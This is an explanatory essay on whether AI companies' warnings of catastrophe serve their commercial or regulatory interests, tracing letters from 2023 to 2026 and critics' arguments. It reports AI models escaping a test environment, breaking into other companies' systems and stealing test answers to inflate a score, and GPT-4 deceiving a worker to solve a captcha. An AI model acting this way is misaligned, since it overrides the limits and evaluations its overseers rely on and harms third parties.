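# Are warnings of AI catastrophe a tool of the AI industry?

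## What the dispute is about and how it grew

Several leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months swarms of rogue AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) might be able to take over the whole internet. He called for an immediate slowdown, and Altman quickly agreed (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). All three companies kept building and selling AI during this period.

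Businesses rarely warn that their own products might kill people, and tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes did, so the AI companies' warnings need explaining. Critics say the warnings benefit the companies by making the product sound powerful, helping to bring about rules that suit established firms, and drawing attention away from damage the product already does. Defenders answer that the fear is older than the companies, and that many experts share it despite gaining nothing from it.

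Some terms recur on all sides. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A *catastrophe warning* is a public statement that AI could cause extinction or a disaster on a comparable scale. *Present harms* are damage AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, labour exploitation, surveillance, copying without consent and pollution. A *frontier company* trains the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are examples. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone may download and run, because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Open release matters for safety because a developer cannot recall a model once others have copies, and commercially because free models compete with paid ones.

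The *AI safety movement* consists of the researchers, nonprofits and donors who work to prevent AI catastrophe. Many have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good.

### Who takes part

Anthropic and OpenAI are the best-known companies that warn of AI catastrophe, but other companies with a great deal of money at stake take the opposite position. Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which designs the chips most AI companies use to train their models. He puts the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and says the leaders who predict one "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Huang also has an interest in the matter, since a slowdown would presumably reduce Nvidia's orders. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta holds that competition and market forces will push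 companies to make their models safe, so the industry doesn't need a common slowdown (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

Safety nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute agree with the companies that warn of catastrophe about the danger, but not always about the remedy. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Companies that hope to build superintelligence would have to stop under such a ban. More than 134,000 people have signed the call.

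Critics of corporate power come mostly from research on bias, labour and the social effects of technology. Their best-known institution is the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where the computer scientist Timnit Gebru works. These critics want more regulation of AI companies, aimed at present harms, and they regard talk of extinction as a way for the companies to avoid such regulation.

Free-market and open-source critics fear that large companies will use regulation against small competitors and open-weight models. When Amodei published his September essay, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya replied that it made the case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. Politicians have since joined these critics. President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and House Speaker Mike Johnson described the fears as a Chinese psychological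 operation, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026).

The people who distrust catastrophe warnings share a suspicion about motives and very little else. Huang dismissed the fears as a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*), and critics of corporate power had been using nearly the same word since 2023. But Huang has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", while the critics at DAIR want the law to restrain those companies.

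### Two letters in 2023

The dispute took its present shape in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), whose signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to cover every key developer and to be verifiable by outsiders. If the labs would not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also quoted OpenAI's own statement that "at some point" the most advanced developers should agree to limit the growth of the computing power behind new models, and answered, "That point is now."

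More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, also signed. The total later passed 31,000. Executives of the biggest AI companies did not sign, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023).

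This letter is hard to describe as an advertisement for the firms it was meant to stop, and the most prominent reply attacked it on other grounds. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". On 31 March Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, disowned this use of their work in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They objected that the letter turned attention to imagined "powerful digital minds", and they blamed longtermism, the view that the far future and the vast numbers of people who might live in it deserve great moral weight now. Meanwhile, they wrote, companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media were spreading, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They argued that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their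 builders".

One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. After the letter appeared, news outlets reported that Musk was backing a ChatGPT competitor. A six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have helped a late entrant.

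The claim that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" is slightly overstated. Its signatories also asked for watermarks on synthetic media, independent audits and legal liability for harm that AI causes, and Gebru and colleagues said they agreed with several of the recommendations. The complaint that the letter contains nothing on workers or stolen data is accurate.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. This time the heads of the big companies signed, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, as did executives from Microsoft and Google. So did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, who had left Google that spring to speak freely. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction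 Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology among the signatories, and notes that "leaders from Meta have not signed". According to Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers kept the text short to make the worry easier to voice, and wanted to make widely known how many experts shared it.

The May statement was so brief that it committed its signatories to nothing. The March request had been for a specific halt to specific work, but executives could sign the May statement and return to training their next model the same afternoon. Critics noticed within hours. "Don't be fooled: it's self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm," said Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, answered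 that it would be reckless to ignore present harms, and also reckless to attend only to them.

Other objections that week were more particular. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) collected several:

- Natasha Lomas, a technology journalist, observed that executives of rival companies were happy to band together over extinction and far more reluctant to meet about harms their tools could be seen causing already.
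- Robert Bateman, a technology writer, recalled that a few weeks earlier Altman had talked of leaving the European market over proposed rules on disclosing training data.
- Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, thought the claim about extinction simply false, and named global warming and nuclear weapons as the real dangers.

Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had made the commercial version of the charge two months earlier, in March, when he argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was good marketing for a man like Altman. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz called the funding of the Center for AI Safety opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected to the executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then been included in the discussions when legislators wrote them. Kantrowitz was speculating,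 and both forms of the charge fit Altman better than they fit a professor of climate science. But the arguments had hardly changed by 2026.

### The incident and the statement of July 2026

The models' behaviour changed, and so did what the companies had to report. OpenAI had already held back GPT-2 in 2019, citing its dangers, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos in April 2026. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way of pausing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code.

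On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a closed test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills, reached the open internet and entered other companies' systems. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers; Axios names Modal Labs as another. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models stole the answers to the test to improve their score. OpenAI called the affair an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), and Altman said that it had forced the company to pause training its models.

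An incident like this is a different kind of evidence from a prediction. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, so OpenAI can hardly have invented the story for effect. But the incident was far less severe than extinction. The models pursued a narrow goal by means their developers had not intended, and a victim with ordinary defences stopped them.

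A week later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI so that safety work can keep up. The signatories argue that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that no company or country dares to slow down alone. They ask the US government to back an international effort to create the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

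The statement asked for the ability to slow AI development, not for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken with many of the signatories. He told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but, as he understood it, the option of one, with a third party to support it. Much of the public heard a stronger request. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a news agency story, said that staff were urging the government to slow development so that safety measures could catch up. Some signatories did want that. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment beneath the statement that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

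On the first day, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub copied the list of signatories, which had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

| Employer | Signatories, 28 July 2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The count kept rising. By early August the programmer Simon Willison was quoting a figure of 1,324.

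Three quarters of the first-day signatories worked for Anthropic or OpenAI. Google and Meta employ far more people, so the difference in the share of staff who signed must be even larger. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Amodei signed it himself, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. Most of these signatories were therefore agreeing with their employers, so the list as a whole was not a staff revolt. The situation was different at Meta, where chief scientist Shengjia Zhao signed the statement and Zuckerberg publicly rejected the idea of a collective slowdown within two months.

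More warnings followed in September. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who had signed in July, resigned publicly, and then Amodei published his essay, which Altman and Musk both endorsed.

### Belief, benefit and truth

People who argue about these warnings often fail to distinguish whether the people giving them believe them, whether they benefit from giving them, and whether the warnings are true.

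Each calls for different evidence. Evidence of whether Amodei or Altman is sincere would include what he said before he had a product to sell, what he says in private, and what he has given up because of his belief. Evidence of whether the warnings benefit the industry would come from sales, investment, legislation and public opinion, and the benefit could be large even if nobody planned it. Whether AI could cause extinction depends on the technology and how people use it, regardless of whether any chief executive is sincere.

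The answers can combine in any way. A seller of burglar alarms profits from the fear of burglars, but he may also fear them himself, and he can be right or wrong about the crime rate. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff came close to this position in the week of the extinction statement. He called the executives' behaviour "a form of bluffing" and compared it to a man shouting "hold me back!", but he also wrote to Popular Science that most of the signatories "mean well".

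Huang appears instead to start from his certainty that there is no danger and conclude that people who warn of it must have ulterior motives. That does not follow, since people often sincerely believe things that are mistaken. The sincerity of a thousand employees does not make them right either, although they know the systems better than most outsiders do.

Who benefits from a warning has a limited bearing on whether it is true. If a warning enriches the person who gives it, that person's word is weaker evidence, and a listener should look harder for witnesses who gain nothing and for facts they can check independently. Musk's endorsement of Amodei's essay is a small example. Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres, which gives him a reason to stay on good terms with Amodei. But he also builds frontier models, and a slowdown would restrict his company too. His interests conflict,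 and a listener can't use them to judge whether a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet.

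## The critics' case: four ways fear could serve an AI company

Critics have described four main ways a company could gain by warning that AI may cause a catastrophe. The warnings could increase its sales, lead to favourable rules and draw attention away from present harms. Talk of machines that "go rogue" can also shift blame from the company to its software when something goes wrong.

Critics often treat the four arguments as one. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) add that fear helps companies recruit, because people like to work on something that sounds important. They note that media companies profit too, since stories of doom attract readers. They also report that some researchers on bias and inequality want the AI safety movement to admit that talk of existential risk helps technology companies, whether or not the risk is real.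 The four arguments are still worth assessing separately, because they rest on different assumptions and different facts would refute them.

### Fear as advertising

The sales argument is that warnings of catastrophe make AI products seem more capable. A buyer who believes that a program could take over the world is unlikely to doubt that it can draft contracts or answer customers' emails. Investors may draw similar conclusions about the company's future earnings. If both groups treat a warning as evidence of what the product can do, it serves as free advertising that brings the company customers and capital.

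Andrew Ng is a computer scientist who helped found Google's deep learning research group and now invests in AI start-ups. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter published in The Batch, he writes that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors, on the reasoning that anything able to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic who agrees with Ng about little else, makes a similar argument in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. Writing a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Marx (2026) said that stories of escaping AI agents generate press and impress potential investors.

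The columnist Parmy Olson calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". But in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, Olson (2026) also thought in April that executives had moved on from talk of extinction and now preferred to warn that AI would destroy jobs. Extinction was back in the headlines by September, but her observation still points to a weakness in the sales argument. A warning about jobs is close to a product claim, because an employer who hears that AI will replace office staff can see how it might lower his wage bill. He learns much less about what AI could do for his business from a warning about extinction. A program could be good at breaking into computers and useless at payroll, and a cautious buyer who hears that nobody can control it may keep it away from his accounts.

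Companies can also make a test result sound more alarming than it was. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published a system card, a document describing the model's training, failures and safety tests. OpenAI wrote in it that GPT-4 had got a gig worker to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites, by pretending to have poor eyesight. The historian Yuval Noah Harari helped make the story famous. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI left out the people who had prompted the model and intervened along the way, and suggests a motive, since such stories may be "the best advertising money can't buy". The omission matters because the story is frightening mainly if the model acted alone. It is harder to say whether OpenAI left those people out to increase sales. A safety nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, had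 run the test, and people also drop details from summaries for more ordinary reasons.

Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos in April 2026 complicates the argument for both sides. The company said that a "large increase in capabilities" had led it not to make the model generally available. A Montreal AI Ethics Institute article about executives who call their own products dangerous opens with that quotation. The statement was strong advertising for Anthropic's engineers, but the company was also giving up sales of the model to the general public, which ordinary advertising is meant to increase.

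A more personal version of the argument concerns vanity. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer's regrets about the atomic bomb, "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." On this view, a scientist who says his invention may end the world is boasting in the only socially acceptable way. Andreessen thinks this explains why people who warn about AI keep building it. That may be true of some of them, but a person can be vain about an invention that really is dangerous, as the atomic bomb was.

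If the sales argument is right, warnings should bring in money. New orders or investment after a warning would be only weak evidence for it, because companies tend to warn when they have a more capable model, which attracts money anyway. Stronger evidence would be executives warning loudest before a funding round while privately telling their boards that there was nothing to fear, which would be hard to explain in any other way. If warnings led customers to cancel or investors to value a company less, that would count against the argument.

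### Criti-hype

Companies have help in spreading the message, some of it from people who dislike them. In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, used the name *criti-hype* for criticism that repeats a seller's boasts but presents them as threats instead of promises. For example, a campaigner who says that a social media company can control its users' minds is repeating what the company's sales staff tell advertisers. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, an interview with Vinsel, applied the idea to AI doom. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, Vinsel told managers that early stories about a new technology are almost always wrong and that overestimating its powers is what makes a bubble.

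Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, explains how criti-hype can mislead lawmakers. The paper is about "Impossible AI", systems sold for tasks that no system could ever perform. One example comes from Faception, an Israeli company that claims it can tell from a picture of someone's face whether they are a terrorist. A critic who warns that Faception will give governments a terrible power to see into people has accepted that the product works. The natural remedy is then to ask for consent, or for equal accuracy across ethnic groups, when the better remedy may be to stop using the product.

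Something similar happened with the European Union's AI Act. The first draft required users of emotion recognition software to notify the people they scanned, and added some data protection. Civil society groups objected that these rules risked legitimising a practice with almost no scientific basis. The final Act bans the software in workplaces and schools, although it exempts the police in criminal cases.

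*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) extends the worry to street protest. Demonstrators carry posters of killer robots next to figures on chatbots' water use. Luccioni and LaCroix think that protesters who lump dozens of different technologies together in this way, as a single being with a will of its own, confirm the picture that companies want investors to have. They would like critics to say which system they object to.

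This advice is good only if the boast is false. Sharma's recommendation to attack the product's basic function is sound for emotion recognition, because psychologists have tested the theory behind it and repeatedly rejected it. Frontier models are different. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of DAIR and the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington compared large language models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give stock answers at random, and denied that they could reason. But by mid-2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's models had broken into other companies' systems. Although reports of the break-in repeat what OpenAI announced, they can't be dismissed as hype, because Hugging Face had already found the intruder in its own servers.

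### Rules that keep competitors out

The charge of regulatory capture rests on three premises. The first is that frightened lawmakers will restrict who may build advanced AI. The second is that the restrictions, such as licences, audits and limits on computing power, will burden a start-up or a volunteer project more than Google. The third is that the largest companies will help write the rules, because lawmakers depend on their expertise. If all three are true, a company that frightens lawmakers gets protection from its competitors, including those who give away open-weight models.

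Economists had a theory of such alliances long before ChatGPT. Yandle (1983), then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, described it in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. After joining the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, he had noticed that businesses did not always oppose costly regulation and sometimes feared losing it. His example was the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, which gives the laws a respectable justification. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they profit when legal sellers are closed.

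Sixteen years later Yandle suggested how to tell when bootleggers are involved. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* argues that they care far more about the details of a rule than its principle. A bootlegger wants a ban on Sunday sales, but an effective ban on Sunday drinking would ruin him. So one should look for clauses that exempt existing firms, stricter limits for newcomers, and requirements to use a particular technology where the law could have set a performance standard. The 1977 Clean Air Act in the United States required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. This pleased most environmental groups and the producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, whose western competitors lost the advantage of selling a cleaner fuel.

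Yandle's best example for the AI dispute is the northern spotted owl. In the early 1990s, courts and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers to protect the bird, and the price of lumber rose steeply. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but its earnings in the first quarter of 1992 were 81 per cent higher than a year earlier. It also employed biologists to look for owls on land it did not own. The biggest firms in an industry can evidently profit from alarm about what the industry does, provided the restrictions fall mostly on others. Yandle's theory explains who supports a rule but not whether the rule is good, and the owls may still have needed protection.

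Andreessen brought the theory into the AI debate in his 2023 essay, and repeated it in a podcast interview that Fortune (2023) reported. He cites the American banking reforms of 2010 as a warning, because reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail" and those banks are now much larger. He also counts as bootleggers anyone whose university, think tank or campaign group pays them to criticise AI. This departs from Yandle, whose bootlegger profits from the restriction itself. A researcher with a grant has an interest in keeping people worried, but doesn't sell anything that becomes scarcer when a law passes. Andreessen's own firm invests in start-ups that would have to pay for compliance. Opponents of a rule can also form an alliance of Baptists and bootleggers, such as a principled believer in open research campaigning alongside an investor in open-weight models.

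In October 2023, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, wrote on social media that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were lobbying on a massive scale and trying to capture AI regulation. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave its models away and had more to lose than most from limits on open release.

The most prominent version of the charge came from the White House. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for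 the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a rebuttal a week later, and Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder and an early backer of OpenAI, defended Anthropic, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. The accusation of strategy fits Clark's essay poorly, because he had asked AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's fears, which would do little to stop a competitor.

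Yandle's clues are the right test here because we can apply them to the text of rules without guessing at anyone's motives. If the companies that warn of catastrophe lobby for licences they already hold or could easily get, or for exemptions for models already on the market, the capture argument gains a good deal of support. If they ask for duties that only the largest developers would have to meet, the argument becomes much weaker. A company might also warn in public while lobbying in private against any binding rules, which would be hypocritical but would not be an attempt to keep competitors out.

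### Drawing attention away from present harms

Hanna and Bender's article is mainly about distraction. They list harms that AI systems already make possible: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software. Yet when AI executives met President Joe Biden in the summer of 2023, they made voluntary commitments on "the most significant sources of AI risks", which Hanna and Bender read as hinting at an apocalypse. The reasoning is that lawmakers and journalists have limited time, and that extinction, being more exciting than a statistic about loan decisions, takes up time they could have spent on those decisions. Companies gain because attention moves from harms whose victims can sue today to one that nobody can sue over yet.

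Bender was still making the argument in 2026, when the BBC published *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*. She saw a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" in the companies' latest warnings, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), a notice from her university. She says the companies warn of a machine that may destroy humanity so that people will overlook "the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation". Marx also argues that the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves.

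The distraction hypothesis rests on a weak premise, that attention to one danger has to come at the expense of another. People who become worried about AI for one reason may be readier to worry about it for others, as happens with food scares. Researchers have tested this directly by showing people warnings of extinction and then asking how much they care about bias or misinformation. A second test is whether parliaments that take up extinction do less about present harms than they otherwise would have, as the hypothesis implies.

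### The comparison with tobacco

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making, has made the distraction argument through a comparison with the tobacco industry's campaign of deceit. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins in December 1953, when the heads of several cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was dangerous. They decided to call for more research rather than contest the findings head-on. For decades they said that the evidence was too weak to justify regulation, and other industries copied their strategy.

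Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies do something "radically new" by shifting attention from current harm to possible catastrophes, which even the nuclear industry never did. In early 2023, European politicians negotiating the AI Act had discrimination and deepfakes in mind. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, was repeating the words of the extinction statement, and moments later she praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this at a secret meeting. He thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

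Denial and alarm can both postpone rules on the product that a company is selling now, the first by casting doubt on the evidence and the second by changing the subject. One company can do both. Kayser-Bril notes that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in a lawsuit in March 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction, a harm that many parents believe they have seen. Google owns YouTube, and the head of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement, which warns of a harm that nobody has seen yet. This is the strongest point in the article, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

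Some of the history is less reliable. Kayser-Bril says that American government documents from 2016 and European ones from 2021 never list societal collapse among the risks of AI. But the White House's main report on AI in October 2016 did mention possible human extinction, and concluded that such long-term concerns should have little influence on current policy. That fits his broader claim that officials were focused on other things, but the idea was not new to them. He also says that a few months after her speech, von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. Sharma gives a more mixed account, in which political compromise did pare the Act down, but the final text prohibits some present uses of AI that the 2021 draft did not.

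The comparison fails more seriously over what the companies knew. Cigarette makers denied a danger that their own scientists had confirmed, and lawyers eventually obtained the memos that proved it. The AI equivalent would be memos in which executives who warn of extinction tell one another that the danger is nonsense. Independent researchers also contradicted the tobacco companies, whereas Hinton, Bengio and many others who don't work for AI companies share the fear, though plenty of their colleagues reject it.

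An AI executive who says that his product might kill people also gives every future plaintiff evidence that the company foresaw the danger. The cigarette companies kept quiet partly because such an admission would have lost them lawsuits and customers. Perhaps AI executives judge that the benefits outweigh this risk. But no tobacco, asbestos or nuclear company ever thought this strategy worth trying, so the claim that AI companies are using it needs better evidence than that it would be convenient for them.

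### When a model "goes rogue"

The argument about blame is less familiar than the others, and the events of July 2026 made it more important. *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* by Atal Ahmadzai (2026) gives its fullest statement. Ahmadzai holds that people at OpenAI chose the test, the model's goal and the barriers around it, and that the company should have had to explain those choices when the model got out and broke into Hugging Face. Instead, he argues, AI laboratories promoted a story about a model that acted by itself. He says this story leaves out flawed protocols, overambitious goals, unchecked competition, weak regulation and corporate secrecy. He writes that a company that describes its software as deceptive or strategic treats a flawed design as if it were a sick or unpredictable person. He compares this with the legal fiction that a corporation is a person, which has long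 protected its owners.

Luccioni and LaCroix reach the same conclusion about the July incident. They argue that OpenAI's security failures came to look like quirks in a model's behaviour, even though investigators could have examined them under ordinary cybersecurity and product safety law. Several writers who make this argument focus on vocabulary. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) discusses "glosslighting", the use of words such as "learn" or "reason" that suggest a human ability to the public but let researchers say they meant only something technical. It draws on earlier findings that human-like descriptions of AI affect whom people hold responsible. In her 2024 book *The AI Mirror*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor instead compares AI systems to mirrors, which reflect what people have written and done and so are not blamed for what they show.

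OpenAI's announcement did little to shift blame from the company to its model. It said that OpenAI's own models, in its own test, had broken into other companies' systems, and news reports around the world named OpenAI in their headlines. Saying that the model chose its own route out of the test environment is also compatible with saying that the staff built that environment poorly. When a wing breaks, accident investigators report both the crack in the metal and the airline's failure to inspect it. Engineers need to know that the model looked for the answers to its test on outside servers although nobody had told it to, because otherwise they will fix the test environment and overlook why the model left it.

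Courts have tended to reject the idea that software can take the blame. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay a customer whom the chatbot had misled. The case shows that a company will try the defence Ahmadzai describes, and that the defence can fail. In 2026 a German court held chatbot operators liable for their systems' false statements. Such rulings remain few and cover only some countries, as Luccioni and LaCroix note. Families who have sued OpenAI over deaths they attribute to ChatGPT are now asking courts to decide who is responsible in much graver cases.

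Describing AI as a creature could even worsen a company's legal position. In English and American common law, the keeper of a tiger is generally liable for the harm it does, however carefully he built the cage, because he chose to keep an animal he knew was dangerous. If judges took Clark's "mysterious creature" seriously, they might well hold Anthropic liable on the same grounds. Some people who warn of catastrophe have also asked for more liability, including the signatories of the March 2023 letter, who wanted developers to be legally responsible for harm that AI causes.

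An experiment could test how much the wording matters. Researchers would give two groups of readers accounts of the July break-in that were identical except that one said the model escaped and the other said OpenAI's staff failed to contain it. They would then ask each group what penalty the company deserved. A clearly lighter penalty from the first group would support Ahmadzai's argument, as would official reports that described the model's cunning at length but never named a manager who approved the test.

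### Two camps with opposite remedies

All of these critics doubt the companies' warnings, but they propose nearly opposite responses. Bender, Gebru, Vallor, Kayser-Bril, Marx and Ahmadzai are critics of corporate power. Hanna and Bender ask for policy that is based on research into documented harms and less reliant on papers from corporate laboratories. Luccioni and LaCroix would apply the law that already governs other companies, including negligence, consumer protection, competition and copyright law. They would also add narrow statutes against particular uses and have companies disclose how much energy, labour and money their systems use.

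Ng, LeCun, Andreessen and Sacks fear the government more than the companies, or at least fear what the companies could do with its help. Andreessen argues in the a16z essay that big AI companies should build "as fast and aggressively as they can", but that the government should give them no protection from start-ups and open-source developers. Ng, who is milder, accepts that AI has harmful applications which need attention. He also warns that any particular person's motives "are hard to guess", so it is better to argue about what a policy would do.

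The camps disagree about more than details. Andreessen's essay lists "AI ethicist" next to "AI safety expert" among the professions whose members are "paid to be doomers", so he would presumably count Gebru and Bender among the bootleggers. He regards efforts to stop AI systems from producing hate speech and misinformation as the work of a "thought police". He objects to fear of most of the harms that the other camp wants people to worry about.

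They also disagree about what the warnings have done. Sacks complains that fear has produced too much regulation, and Kayser-Bril that it has produced too little. Both could be right if frightened lawmakers passed costly rules about hypothetical dangers and neglected the actual ones. The journalist Karl Bode holds roughly this view. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, he accuses executives of scaring lawmakers into rules that permit surveillance and pollution and disadvantage smaller and foreign competitors. His version is coherent, but it also assumes the most, since the companies must both get the rules they want and prevent the ones they don't.

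Some critics, such as the computer scientist Cal Newport, fit in neither camp. Newport calls the warnings "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he asks the laboratories to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products, who explain what a product is for, justify its cost and say they don't intend to cause a disaster with it. He thinks they can build useful products on today's models without moving towards existential harm. If he is wrong, laboratories that followed his advice would stop warning people about a danger that still existed.

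The two camps could agree on little in practice, as their responses to state law show. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a Colorado law against discrimination by hiring software as a notable example of a law aimed at one particular use of AI. In December 2025, President Trump, whom Sacks was then advising, ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws and singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

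## The defenders' case: the warnings are older and wider than the companies

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks this debate is easy to resolve, unlike many others about AI. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) goes through the motives that critics suspect (advertising, distraction, regulatory capture) and calls all of these stories "clearly false". He argues that experts with no ties to the big AI companies are as worried as the people who work there, that the executives were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies, and that a corporate plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

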